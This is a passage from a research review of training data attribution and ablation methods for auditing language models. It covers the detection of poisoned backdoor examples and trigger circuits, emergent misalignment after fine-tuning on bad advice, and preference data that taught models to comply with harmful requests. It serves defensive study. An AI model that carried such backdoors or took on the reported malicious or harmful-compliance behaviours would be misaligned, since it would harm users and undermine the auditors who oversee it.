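GAS, which Hammoudeh and Lowd used successfully to find poisoned examples, is essentially Grad-Cos summed over the training run. It works because it compares each training example with a triggered query instead of with itself. An auditor who chose a method by how well it finds flipped labels would have rejected the idea behind GAS.

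*Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) also reports both measures, but for scores computed on untrained networks with random weights. TRAK did best on both measures, representer point selection was close to random on both, and influence functions and TracIn fell in between.

Surprisingly, even untrained networks give useful scores. An experiment with GPT-2 compared TRAK scores from the model before and after fine-tuning on the dataset in question, checking both against the real outputs of fine-tuned models. The LDS was 0.182 before fine-tuning and 0.161 after it. A method can therefore get a typical LDS for a language model without using anything the audited model learned from the data. This is a serious limitation for an auditor, because a backdoor exists only in the trained model.

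### Examples of the same kind

The most useful numbers come from Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*. They computed LDS by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, on 100 random subsets each of FLAN, Tulu and SafeRLHF. They also measured how often the top-ranked training examples had the same label as the query. The label was the task type in FLAN, the original source in Tulu, and whether the response was safe in SafeRLHF.

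| Method | FLAN: LDS | Same label | Tulu: LDS | Same label | SafeRLHF: LDS | Same label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoGRA, 1,152 dimensions | 0.133 | 71.6% | 0.102 | 76.6% | 0.248 | 78.0% |
| LoGRA, 18,432 dimensions | 0.198 | 85.4% | 0.149 | 86.0% | 0.268 | 83.2% |
| GTE-Small | 0.009 | 50.6% | 0.011 | 76.6% | 0.268 | 90.6% |
| AirRep | 0.211 | 86.4% | 0.151 | 88.2% | 0.461 | 87.2% |

The rank correlation between LDS and label matching is 1.00 on FLAN, 0.95 on Tulu and 0.40 on SafeRLHF. With only four methods, two unrelated rankings would match perfectly one time in 24.

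GTE-Small is a general-purpose text encoder that compares what texts are about without using the audited model. AirRep, the researchers' own method, starts from GTE-Small and trains it to predict which of two random training subsets will give a lower loss on a query, which is very close to what LDS measures. On FLAN, this training greatly improved both results. On SafeRLHF, it raised the LDS from 0.268 to 0.461 but lowered the share of matching safety labels from 90.6% to 87.2%. Sun and colleagues think the share fell because AirRep's training data contained no harmful content.

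However, a matching label is weak evidence that a training example caused an unsafe answer, because the examples that contributed to the answer may include safe ones and exclude some unsafe ones. On SafeRLHF, GTE-Small could be better at finding unsafe text but worse at finding causes.

### Unsafe text

The unsafe examples in DATE-LM were rarer. Jiao and colleagues mixed fewer than 100 of them with 10,000 harmless conversations and measured AUPRC, using separate unsafe examples as queries. They did not compute LDS because it requires retraining hundreds of models, which they considered infeasible at larger scales.

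Some of the same methods appear in the experiments of Sun and colleagues, which allows a rough comparison, though the models and datasets differ. On SafeRLHF, hidden-state similarity had an LDS of 0.12, compared with 0.26 for LESS. In DATE-LM, hidden-state similarity was better than LESS at finding unsafe examples on Llama-3.1-8B, with an AUPRC of 0.989 against 0.627, but slightly worse on Pythia-1B, with 0.672 against 0.704.

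Jiao and colleagues then added decoys, such as refusals of harmful requests, to the harmless data. On Llama-3.1-8B, hidden-state similarity dropped to 0.585 and LESS to 0.372. But the order of the methods changed little. Rank correlations between the versions with and without decoys were 0.80 to 0.94 on the three models. This is some evidence that detection rankings don't depend on every detail of the task.

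WildGuard, a classifier that judges whether text is harmful, scored 0.827 without decoys and 0.817 with them. It doesn't estimate influence, so it has no counterfactual score. An auditor looking for recognisably harmful documents may do better with a classifier than with any attribution method. A classifier would be much less useful against poisons that look like ordinary text.

### From mislabelled examples to poisons

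A method's success at finding mislabelled examples is especially poor evidence that it can find poisoned ones. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, 10% of the labels were wrong. That many errors lower accuracy on ordinary inputs, and each error is hard for the network to learn because it contradicts the correctly labelled examples around it. Poisoned examples, by contrast, can be a tiny share of the data. They reinforce each other, and a good backdoor leaves accuracy on ordinary inputs intact.

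Self-influence is the wrong score for finding well-learned poisons. For Grad-Dot, an example's influence on itself is the squared length of its gradient, so low loss reduces its score even more. Self-influence would rank a half-learned mislabelled image near the top and a thoroughly learned poison near the bottom.

For poisons themselves, three comparisons across experiments suggest that LDS can favour the wrong method:

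- Park and colleagues classed gradient agreement, the principle behind GAS, with heuristics that pick convincing examples but cannot make meaningful counterfactual predictions for large networks. GAS nevertheless found ten poisoned film reviews among more than 67,000 clean ones almost perfectly.
- TRAK had a better LDS than TracIn in dattri, but in the test by Li and colleagues of a backdoor with decoys, TracIn found most of the poisons and TRAK found few.
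- STRIDE had a higher LDS than LoGRA on ordinary fine-tuning data but found only about half as many leaked mathematics problems.

None of these is a controlled comparison. In the second, TRAK's lead in dattri on the larger networks depended on averaging over several trained models, which is rarely practical for a large language model. Settling the question would require computing both measures on the same poisoned models.

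TracIn may also have a lower LDS because it describes one training run, whereas LDS tests predictions about a whole class of runs. Zhang and colleagues point out this difference, and *ExPLAIND* (2025) draws the same distinction for its own scores. A method could therefore score lower on LDS for being specific to the one trained model an auditor has to explain. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, since a reliable backdoor appears in nearly every run that includes the poisoned examples.

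### How much a small difference in LDS means

Noise in LDS makes any comparison of rankings less certain. On SafeRLHF, the larger version of LoGRA had an LDS of 0.2682 and GTE-Small had 0.2680. If their order had been reversed, the rank correlation with label matching would have been 0.80 instead of 0.40.

Part of the noise comes from the choice of subsets. For a method with no predictive power, a Spearman correlation over $m$ subsets has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{m-1}$, or 0.14 for the 50 subsets that Deng and colleagues used. Averaging over 500 queries would reduce this to 0.006 if the errors were independent, but every query uses the same 50 retrained models, so an unlucky choice of subsets can affect many queries at once and the true error is larger.

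Training randomness lowers every method's score on a query in the same proportion, so differences between methods look smaller. At the median noise level that Vary and colleagues found for their CIFAR-10 classifier, a true gap of 0.04 in the Pearson version of LDS shrinks to 0.019 with one run per subset and 0.031 with five. Bae and colleagues used up to 100 runs for each of 100 subsets, which would preserve nearly all of the gap but takes 10,000 training runs.

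Deng and colleagues measured the remaining uncertainty by repeating the evaluation for two networks, with five training seeds and then with five new sets of subsets. The errors were small except for methods whose LDS was close to zero, so large gaps such as TRAK's lead are probably real.

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares its method with EK-FAC, the widely used version of influence functions. The method perturbs the trained network's parameters and gives a training example a high score if its loss moves together with the query's. The study repeated everything five times, including the retraining. The method's counterfactual score was slightly lower than EK-FAC's on larger subsets of CIFAR-10, though the gap was within the margin of error. It was slightly higher on smaller subsets and lower on a 14-million-parameter language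 model. Which method scores higher thus depends on the set-up, and the study includes no detection test that could show which one an auditor should prefer.

The compute LDS requires discourages such repeats. quanda's *Linear Datamodeling Score (LDS)* documentation describes LDS as the most compute-intensive benchmark in the toolkit and says it uses 100 subset models by default. It gives no results for particular methods, so it adds no evidence on whether a method's LDS predicts how well it detects poisoned examples.

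### Equal scores and different suspects

Two methods with the same LDS can also name very different examples. Over all subsets of a fixed size, the correlation between two methods' predictions equals the Pearson correlation between their lists of scores. If each method's predictions correlate with the real outputs at $r$, the correlation $c$ between the two lists must satisfy

$$c\ \ge\ 2r^2-1.$$

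At $r=0.9$, the lists must have a correlation of at least 0.62. At $r=0.2$, which is typical of the language-model results above, their correlation can be as low as −0.92, so the lists could be almost opposite.

In practice, lists from different families of methods are closer to unrelated than to opposite. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods for Language Models* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven language models with up to 8 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on five datasets. Gradient-based rankings had a negligible correlation with rankings from text encoders. The paper also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing gives 50%. Between methods from different families, accuracy exceeded 65% only when one method compared wording and the other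 used a text encoder.

Schoenegger and Roth did not measure LDS or detection. They suggest that methods from different families perform similarly on practical tasks because they agree about which of two examples matters more, even when their full rankings differ. Their results make this doubtful for most pairs of families, which also agreed only weakly on those comparisons, and they call for direct tests. Until those are done, two methods with an LDS of about 0.2 may give an auditor largely unrelated lists of suspect examples.

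## Can component scores locate a backdoor inside a network?

Component scores can locate a backdoor if the auditor already has inputs that trigger it. Shah and colleagues used their method, COAR, to pick out 25 filters in a backdoored image classifier, about 1% of the total. Switching off those filters removed most of the backdoor's effect. But they knew the trigger and compared images with and without it. Studies of backdoors in language models mostly depend on the same kind of comparison. Some found that a component can respond strongly to a trigger without controlling the behaviour.

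### How COAR scores a component

COAR fits its linear formula to the outputs of many random ablations by least squares. If zeroing the components in subset $C_j$ gives the output $f_q(C_j)$, it finds the constant $b$ and the scores $w_i$ that solve

$$\min_{b,\,w}\ \sum_{j=1}^{m}\Big(b+\sum_{i\notin C_j}w_i-f_q(C_j)\Big)^2 .$$

The score $w_i$ estimates how much the output falls, on average, when component $i$ joins a random set of ablated components.

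On an ImageNet classifier with 5% of its filters ablated, COAR's predictions had an average correlation of 0.65 with the real margins. The best of four simpler methods, which ablates one filter at a time and records the change, reached 0.34. On a CIFAR-10 classifier with 10% ablated, COAR reached 0.74. On two small language models with 2.5% of their components ablated, it averaged 0.85 for GPT-2 on children's stories and 0.66 for Phi-2 on yes-or-no questions about a passage.

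Part of COAR's lead probably comes from being tested on the same kind of network its scores were fitted to, one missing a random 5% of its filters. Ablating one filter at a time instead measures each filter's effect in an otherwise intact network. COAR's scores predict best when the evaluator ablates about the same fraction of filters as in the fitting. On CIFAR-10, the performance of scores fitted at 10% fell from 0.74 to 0.68 when the evaluator ablated 15%.

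### Twenty-five filters behind a blue square

For the backdoor experiment, Shah and colleagues added a small blue square to the corner of half the airplane pictures in CIFAR-10. That made 2,500 poisoned images, or 5% of the training set, all with correct labels. The trained classifier classified 89% of ordinary test images correctly. When the researchers added the square to those images, accuracy dropped to 37%, because the network misclassified many of them as airplanes.

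They then used COAR-EDIT, a procedure that turns scores into a choice of components to ablate. They took ten training images, each in a version with the square and a version without it, and computed COAR scores for both versions. For each filter they calculated a t-statistic:

$$t_i=\frac{\mu_i(T)-\mu_i(R)}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2(T)/|T|+\sigma_i^2(R)/|R|}} .$$

$T$ is the set of triggered images, $R$ is the set of clean images, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i^2$ are the mean and variance of filter $i$'s score over a set. A strongly negative value means the filter hurts the correct answer more on triggered images than on clean ones.

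Ablating the 25 filters with the most negative values raised accuracy on triggered images from 37% to 84% and changed accuracy on clean images by no more than one point. The correlation between the network's outputs on the two versions of an image rose from 0.41 to 0.92, so the square had little effect on the edited network's outputs. This is a convincing removal test, though the remaining gap of about five points could mean that a little of the backdoor survived.

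### What the matched pairs contributed

The result depended heavily on comparing matched images. A filter that matters equally to every image gets a t-statistic of about zero, however large its score, so the filters the network needs for ordinary recognition drop out of the ranking.

Suppose a filter has an average score of −0.5 on triggered images and 0 on clean ones, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in each set. With ten images in each set, its t-statistic is −5.6, which would stand out. Now suppose the auditor doesn't know the trigger, and only one of her ten suspect images contains it. The t-statistic shrinks to about −0.5, and several hundred of the network's roughly 2,300 filters would have a lower t-statistic by chance.

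An auditor may be unable to make even one matched pair. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a language model that agrees with any answer the user suggests, right or wrong, if the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:". Its accuracy on ordinary questions is unchanged at about 88%, so an auditor testing the model's behaviour would have to guess the phrase.

COAR's average correlation over ordinary images is not enough to determine whether it can find a backdoor. A correlation of 0.74 leaves about 45% of the variance unexplained, and the effects of the 25 filters could have been in either the explained or the unexplained portion. Shah and colleagues did not report the correlation on triggered images or try any other attribution method on the backdoor.

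The method that scored 0.34 might have found the same filters. The t-statistic depends on how a filter's score differs between two versions of an image, so any error a method makes on both versions cancels out. If each of the 25 filters has its own effect, ablating them one at a time would show it. This check would take about 2,300 runs per image instead of COAR's 50,000.

COAR-EDIT also worked on behaviours that no attacker had planted. The table compares the backdoor with four of these. In the last row, the researchers were trying to make the classifier fail.

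| Behaviour | Components ablated | Accuracy on affected images before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square makes images look like airplanes | 25 (1%) | 37 | 84 |
| Words pasted onto a photo mislead the classifier | 300 (0.4%) | 51 | 89 |
| Classifier misjudges the hair colour of blond men | 26 (0.1%) | 47 | 85 |
| Classifier mistakes waterbirds on land for land birds | 210 (0.9%) | 64 | 83 |
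| Classifier recognises chain-link fences | 8 (0.04%) | 66 | 20 |

The researchers supplied examples of the behaviour every time, but the examples did not have to be exact. They found the 300 components in the second row using images with words added by computer, and ablating those components also raised accuracy on photographs of objects with real written labels, from 54% to 86%. An auditor who knows roughly what a trigger looks like might therefore be able to find the relevant components using an imitation of it.

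### Backup components

Ablating a component can have little effect even if the network normally relies on it, because other components make up for the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that ablating one attention layer of a language model during factual recall increased another layer's effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) gives a way to measure this. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct word, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up 0.3.

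The best-studied case is in GPT-2 small. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model has to answer "Mary", and three attention heads normally supply much of the signal for that name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablating all three changes the original 2.57 margin between the two names by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. Ablating all eleven heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as their individual effects would suggest.

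Gong and colleagues also prove that some scores cannot identify a backup. If a backup does nothing until the main components fail, it can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect as an irrelevant component, so no score computed from those three quantities can distinguish the two. COAR could in principle distinguish them, because it ablates many components at once, but its random ablations would rarely remove all three main heads together.

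Their solution, CoAx, is to remove the known main components $S$ first. For every other component $u$, they measure how much the output changes when they ablate $u$, and compare that with the change when $S$ is still in place:

$$\text{score}(u)=E(u\mid S\text{ removed})-E(u\mid S\text{ present}).$$

On the GPT-2 task, this method found the eight backups among 141 heads with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best score from the intact model. On average, about eight non-backup heads ranked above each backup, compared with about 45 under the intact-model score. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage lowered the AUROC to 0.40, so the result depends on which heads are removed.

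COAR-EDIT could supply the main components that CoAx needs as a starting point. An auditor could ablate the 25 filters, then test which other filters now matter more on triggered images. That would take fewer than 5,000 runs per image. In the blue-square experiment there was little left to find, because ablating the 25 filters together had already disabled most of the backdoor.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that a supposed backup is usually a counterweight, which pushes against the main component all the time. Ablating the main component also weakens this push, which makes it look as if a dormant backup had switched on.

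To test this, they gradually weakened the main component's signal in four language models that were judging statements true or false. The other components' contributions mostly changed linearly, whereas a backup that switches on should do nothing until the signal falls below some level. Of the 81 neurons and similar units they examined, 52 counteracted the signal and 16 reinforced it.

If this holds for backdoors, it would help auditors, because a counterweight leaves traces in the intact model. Using only the network's weights, Ahmad and colleagues compared the direction in which the main component writes with the direction that each unit reads. How closely the two directions matched had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the strength of the link they later measured. The proof by Gong and colleagues doesn't cover scores based on the weights, so this result doesn't contradict it. But Ahmad and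 colleagues chose their units because they were linked to words about truth and falsehood, so the result may not apply to a planted trigger.

### What switching a component off does

Setting a component to zero can do more than remove the trigger's influence. Ahmad and colleagues treat every ablation as a dose, which one can measure by comparing it with a swap. If a component has activation $a$ on a triggered input and $a'$ on the matching clean input, then setting it to $v$ gives a dose of

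$$k=\frac{a-v}{a-a'} .$$

A dose of 1 returns the component to its value without the trigger. If the activation is 3 with the trigger and 1 without it, zeroing gives a dose of 1.5, which overshoots. Zeroing also changes the activation on the clean input, where it should have stayed at 1. The dose depends on the input, so the same ablation can be too strong for some queries and too weak for others.

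For COAR, the choice of ablation seems to matter little on ordinary images. Shah and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment, halving the activations instead of zeroing them. The average correlation stayed above 0.75 for most ablated fractions from 1% to 40%, and the resulting scores also predicted the effects of zeroing. However, zeroing 15% of the filters at random lowered the accuracy of the image classifiers considerably, so scores from heavy ablation partly reflect how a broken network behaves.

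Other methods are more sensitive to how activations are changed. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) compared attribution methods on language models, first by swapping in activations from another input and then by setting activations to zero. Gradient-based methods that did well in the first test did much worse in the second. An evaluator who zeroes components could therefore prefer a different method from one who swaps activations, even on the same model and task.

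### Heads and layers in language models

Much of the detailed work on backdoors in language models uses Gaperon, a family of English-French models whose developers planted harmless triggers during pretraining. One three-word Latin phrase makes the models continue an English text in French, and another makes them switch to German.

In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads involved in the backdoor. They ran the models on texts with a fake Latin trigger, replaced one head's output with its average output under the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the French or German continuation became. Of the ten heads with the largest effects, three to six were also among the top ten for ordinary French or German. The backdoor appears to reuse some of the same heads that normally choose the language, so ablating them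 could damage normal abilities.

To validate the result, Lasnier and colleagues ablated the heads that the two lists shared and compared the effect with that of ablating random heads. For German, the correct continuation became less probable, as expected. For French, the ranking of heads was clear, but ablating the shared heads had no significant effect in the models with 8 and 24 billion parameters. They think this is because French is almost a default language for these models, but backup heads could also explain it.

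The French backdoor in the 8-billion-parameter model was spread over many attention heads. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) replaced the trigger with noise, then restored one component at a time. No single head in the layers that recognise the trigger recovered more than about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together recovered 20% to 25%.

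A feed-forward block in the last layer restored 62%, but it also handles ordinary French. The attention block in layer 17 restored the next most, 22%, but knocking it out did not reliably stop the switch to French. Corrupting the model's internal state at the last token of the trigger stopped the switch most reliably. This worked at every layer but sometimes made the output nonsensical.

Some of these percentages depend on how the researchers destroyed the trigger. Random noise produced garbage in six of ten sample texts, so they repeated the main measurements with common English words instead. The two versions agreed to within about three percentage points in the later layers, but in layer 3, restoring the internal state at the last trigger token recovered 1% of the effect with noise and 47% with English words.

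A backdoor can also be much more concentrated. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports that disabling single attention heads in a model's critical layers cut attack success by 38% to 60%. The researchers disabled a head by making it attend equally to all earlier tokens instead of switching it off. These figures are not directly comparable with those for Gaperon because they measure attack success, not a difference in logits.

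### Features that detect a trigger but do not control it

A component can detect a trigger almost perfectly and still be useless for removing the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) studied the same triggers with sparse autoencoders, small networks that represent a model's internal activity as a combination of many learned features, only a few of which are active at once.

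They looked for features that fired on triggered prompts but not on general text or ordinary translation requests. Without the translation requests, a feature for writing French would look like a feature of the backdoor. They scored each feature by F1, which is 1 if the feature fires on every triggered prompt and on nothing else. They then ablated the best features to see if the switch disappeared, and activated features in prompts without the trigger to see if it appeared.

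In layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, one feature of the attention output had an F1 of 1.0 for the French trigger. Yet ablating the selected attention features did not affect the switch to French, and activating one produced French in only 1% of prompts. Features of the residual stream, the running total that every layer adds to, had similar F1 scores but much larger effects. Ablating them cut the rate of French on triggered prompts from 82% to 3%, and activating one produced French in 89% of prompts without the trigger. For German, ablating residual stream features cut the rate from 92% to zero, but activating them hardly ever produced German.

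*Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) reports that triggers make some heads' attention patterns nearly identical. The 99th percentile of similarity was 0.99 with one kind of trigger and 0.91 on clean text. This similarity could help an auditor flag suspicious inputs, but it does not show that those heads cause the backdoor behaviour.

### Searching for the components directly

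In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) train two masks at once to select which components to keep, instead of scoring components individually. One mask must leave a network that behaves normally with or without the trigger, and the other must leave a circuit that produces the attacker's output when the trigger is present. Extra terms in the training objective penalise overlap between the two and keep the backdoor circuit small.

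The identified circuit contained 0.42% of the model's units. Ablating it cut attack success from 100% to 0.4% and preserved over 99% of general performance. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports neutralising backdoors by removing selected neurons while preserving the model's usefulness.

For an auditor who wants to disable a known backdoor, the *SafeSeek* result is better than anything in the Gaperon studies. It is weaker as an explanation, because the search optimises for almost the same thing that the test measures. A successful ablation shows that removing these units is enough to break the backdoor, but removing a different set might work equally well. Training the masks several times and comparing the selected units would show how much the selection depends on chance.

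The search also requires both the trigger and the attacker's intended output. Antoun and colleagues tried to relax this requirement by training autoencoders on text from which they had removed the triggers. In layer 15, activating single features still produced French or German in over 90% of ordinary prompts. But passing the model's activity through these autoencoders alone suppressed most of the backdoor, so they could not test ablation there. They could test it in layer 26, where ablation cut the rate of French from 75% to 39% and of German from 92% to 39%. They still needed triggered prompts to choose which features to ablate.

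## Are harmful behaviours caused by a few training examples or by many?

A few hundred planted documents can cause a backdoor, but most other harmful behaviours that researchers have traced seem to depend on thousands of training examples. When researchers removed the worst tenth or fifth of the data and retrained, the behaviour usually weakened but rarely disappeared.

A cause is concentrated if removing a small set of examples makes the behaviour disappear. It is diffuse if the behaviour persists until most of the responsible examples are gone. The definition uses removal because a small set can be enough to teach a behaviour without being necessary for it. In a saturated backdoor, for example, the behaviour can survive the removal of some poisoned documents because the rest are enough to teach it. The backdoor still counts as concentrated because all its poisoned documents together are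 a tiny part of the training data.

### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after someone fine-tunes a model on a narrow dataset of flawed answers. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks answered with insecure code. The model began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same effect with wrong advice about health, law, cars and several other subjects. When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank.

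Wang and colleagues traced the effect to a few directions in the model's internal activity, which they call persona features. The strongest one responds to speech by morally questionable characters. Pushing GPT-4o along that direction made its answers malicious, and pushing a misaligned model the other way suppressed the malice. They argue that the model learned such characters in pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens one of them, including all the character's other habits. If so, every example that strengthens the character contributes a little, and the cause should be spread across many examples.

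Experiments by Wang and colleagues support this. They kept the dataset at 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad ones. Misaligned answers appeared once 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, but with code, 75% of the examples had to be insecure. The strongest persona feature was already more active with 5% bad data, when the model still gave no misaligned answers. A test that removes bad data and measures only the model's answers could therefore succeed even though some of that data's influence remains.

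The 6,000 examples are a tiny part of the model's training data, so an auditor who traces the behaviour to that dataset has found a concentrated cause. It is harder to tell whether a few examples within the dataset are responsible.

### Unequal effects within a bad dataset

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open language model, on 5,900 examples of wrong career advice. They used influence functions to rank the examples by how much each contributed to misaligned answers. For comparison, they also ranked the examples with WildGuard, a classifier of harmful text. Then they removed a fifth of the data, about 1,180 examples, and retrained the model 12 times for each way of choosing which examples to remove.

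| Examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| Random 20% | About 45% |
| Most influential 20% | About 40% |
| Least influential 20% | Almost 55% |
| Most harmful 20% according to WildGuard | About 45% |
| Least harmful 20% according to WildGuard | About 47% |

Some examples have more effect than others, but the misalignment comes from many of them, since removing the 1,180 most influential left about nine-tenths of it. But very small sets were enough to produce it. Training on a random 5% of the data, or 295 examples, gave slightly more misalignment than training on all of it. The choice of examples mattered more at this size, with misalignment rates of up to 60% for one selection of 5% and only 20% for another. When the researchers repeated examples to keep the amount of training constant, even the most influential 1% produced most of the misalignment.

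The share of bad examples in the training data seems to matter a great deal. When Wang and colleagues mixed 300 bad examples with 5,700 good ones, they got no misaligned answers, whereas Paulo and colleagues got misaligned answers from about 300 bad examples alone. The comparison is rough because the models and subjects differ. With backdoors, by contrast, the number of poisoned examples needed stays nearly constant as the dataset grows.

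Dilution may also explain why removing the least influential examples made the model worse. Many of those examples were only mildly bad and probably weakened the effect of the others. One recommended a beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years of experience, while one of the most influential examples told a digital strategist to avoid courses and post on social media at random.

The ranking was informative across its whole range. Paulo and colleagues split the examples into ten equal groups by influence and trained a model on each. Compared with training on random examples, the most influential group gave a misalignment rate about 20 points higher and the least influential about 20 points lower, and the rate fell fairly steadily in between.

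The worst examples also depended on the model. Rankings from two training runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice and sometimes negative for career and educational advice. Filtering OLMo's data with another model's scores usually had a smaller effect than filtering with its own. An auditor should therefore compute the scores on the model she is auditing if she can.

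The finding that the cause is diffuse is well supported for these datasets, because it rests on many retrained models and three subjects. However, the researchers built each dataset entirely from wrong advice, so a diffuse cause was likely. We can therefore infer little from this result about a dataset with only a handful of bad examples.

### Attributing to a direction instead of a query

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, argue that explaining a single answer tends to turn up training examples with similar wording. They instead attribute an internal direction $v$ that stands for a trait, such as "evil". If $a(q)$ is the model's activity at one layer on query $q$, the score of example $i$ is

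$$\tau_i(v)=-\,\nabla_\theta\big(v^{\top}a(q)\big)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z_i).$$

This is an ordinary influence function whose output function is the activity along $v$. The minus sign is there because training moves the parameters against the gradient of the loss.

When asked about revenge, the model gave a violent answer that also mentioned identity checks and privacy. Influence functions traced the answer to groups of training examples about legal terms and tax relief, while Concept Influence traced it to groups about crime, conspiracy theories and historical oppression.

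Kowal and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, using four datasets in which half the examples were bad medical advice, insecure code, extreme opinions or wrong solutions to maths problems, with one kind in each dataset. Removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining weakened the trait, and Concept Influence did this better than ordinary influence functions. A method that only measures how strongly each training example activates the direction was 20 times faster but sometimes failed completely on the maths problems.

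Training on only the top 10% to 20% of examples could make a model much more "evil" than training on the full dataset. With insecure code, the "evil" score was about ten times higher. Kowal and colleagues conclude that a small fraction of the data can dominate misalignment, but this is too strong because half of the full dataset consisted of good examples. A subset made up almost entirely of bad examples would do more damage than the full set even if every bad example had the same effect. The experiment also doesn't show whether the behaviour depends on the subset, only that the subset is enough to cause it.

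They did test one concentrated cause, a trigger planted in a small story-writing model with 33 million parameters. Without using knowledge of the trigger, they picked out internal features that had appeared during the backdoor training and attributed those features to training examples. The resulting scores identified the poisoned examples with an AUPRC of 0.946. This result is promising, but it comes from a toy model and measures only detection.

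### Finding all the bad examples or the worst ones

In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. For each method, they removed the 6,000 examples it ranked highest, then retrained.

| Ranking method | Bad examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
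| Influence functions | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Similarity of changes in internal activity | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 5,837 | 0% |

The probe is a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input. The judge is a separate language model that rates the text of each training example. Some misalignment remained with 1,417 bad examples left, but none with 163 left, as one would expect if many examples contributed to it.

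Influence functions did poorly here but well in a similar mixture that Paulo and colleagues tested. In that mixture, WildGuard separated bad advice from good almost perfectly (AUROC 0.9998, against 0.917 for influence functions). But removing the examples that influence functions ranked highest reduced misalignment slightly more than removing those that WildGuard ranked highest.

The number of examples removed probably explains much of the difference. Paulo and colleagues removed 20% of a dataset that was half bad, so most of the bad examples stayed whatever the method, and removing the worst ones helped. Rosser and Lee removed exactly as many examples as were bad, so recognising bad advice was enough. An auditor therefore needs attribution less if she can recognise the bad examples by reading them and is able to delete them all.

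### A harmful behaviour that nobody planted

The best natural case comes from OLMo 2 7B. *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, a study by the interpretability company Goodfire, found that one stage of training had taught the model to comply with harmful requests if they came with a harmless formatting instruction. Before that stage, the model always refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. Afterwards, it still refused the plain request but complied 95% of the time when the prompt set a 50-word limit.

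The stage in question was preference training. Each of its 378,000 examples is a pair of responses to the same prompt, and training makes the accepted response more likely relative to the rejected one. To trace the behaviour, the researchers collected 150 prompts on which the model had started to comply. They averaged the difference in internal activity between the new harmful response and the old refusal, which gave a direction $v$. They then scored each training pair by how closely its own difference matched that direction:

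$$\tau_i=\cos\big(a(\text{accepted}_i)-a(\text{rejected}_i),\ v\big).$$

In the highest-ranked pairs, the accepted response complied with a crude or explicit request and the rejected one declined. In the lowest-ranked pairs it was the other way round, so the dataset trained the model both to comply with such requests and to decline them.

Removing the top 30,000 pairs (8% of the data) and retraining cut the rate of harmful responses by 63% compared with a model retrained on the unmodified data. The researchers measured this on 120 separate prompts from real conversations. The reduction is good evidence that the selected pairs contributed to the behaviour.

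Swapping the accepted and rejected responses in those pairs cut the rate by 78%, but this is weaker evidence about the cause. Swapping removes 30,000 pairs that may have taught compliance and adds as many as 30,000 that teach refusal. The added pairs could reduce harmful responses even if the original pairs had not caused those responses.

The study doesn't establish how many of the 30,000 pairs were needed, because the researchers didn't look for the smallest set that would have worked. They tried removing 3,000, 12,000 and 30,000 pairs, and the probe's largest reduction in the behaviour came at 30,000. When they removed only 3,000, a language-model judge and a gradient-based method each reduced the behaviour more than the probe did, so the best method depended on how many pairs they removed.

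Twenty language models had written the responses, and the largest cut, 84%, came from dropping every pair that involved any of four of them. This was a much blunter change, since it would have removed about 37% of the pairs if all 20 models had contributed equally. The four ranking methods that the researchers tried for choosing which models to drop also each gave a different set of four.

The cause lies somewhere between concentrated and diffuse. Removing 30,000 pairs, or 8% of the data, eliminated most of the behaviour, a stronger result than Paulo and colleagues got from removing 20%. But that is far more pairs than a person could check, and over a third of the behaviour remained.

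A later study, Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, examined about 260,000 preference pairs used for newer OLMo models. This was possible because Ai2, the institute that develops the models, publishes every preferred and rejected response. Training on these pairs also weakened refusals, and the study traced much of this effect to requests framed as fiction. Intervening on the data or the training fixed that problem, but only partly reduced the model's tendency to invent web links and did not fully remove its habit of flattering users who asked nonsensical physics questions. The remaining effects might come from pairs that the method missed or from a more diffuse cause.

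### Harmless-looking data that weakens refusals

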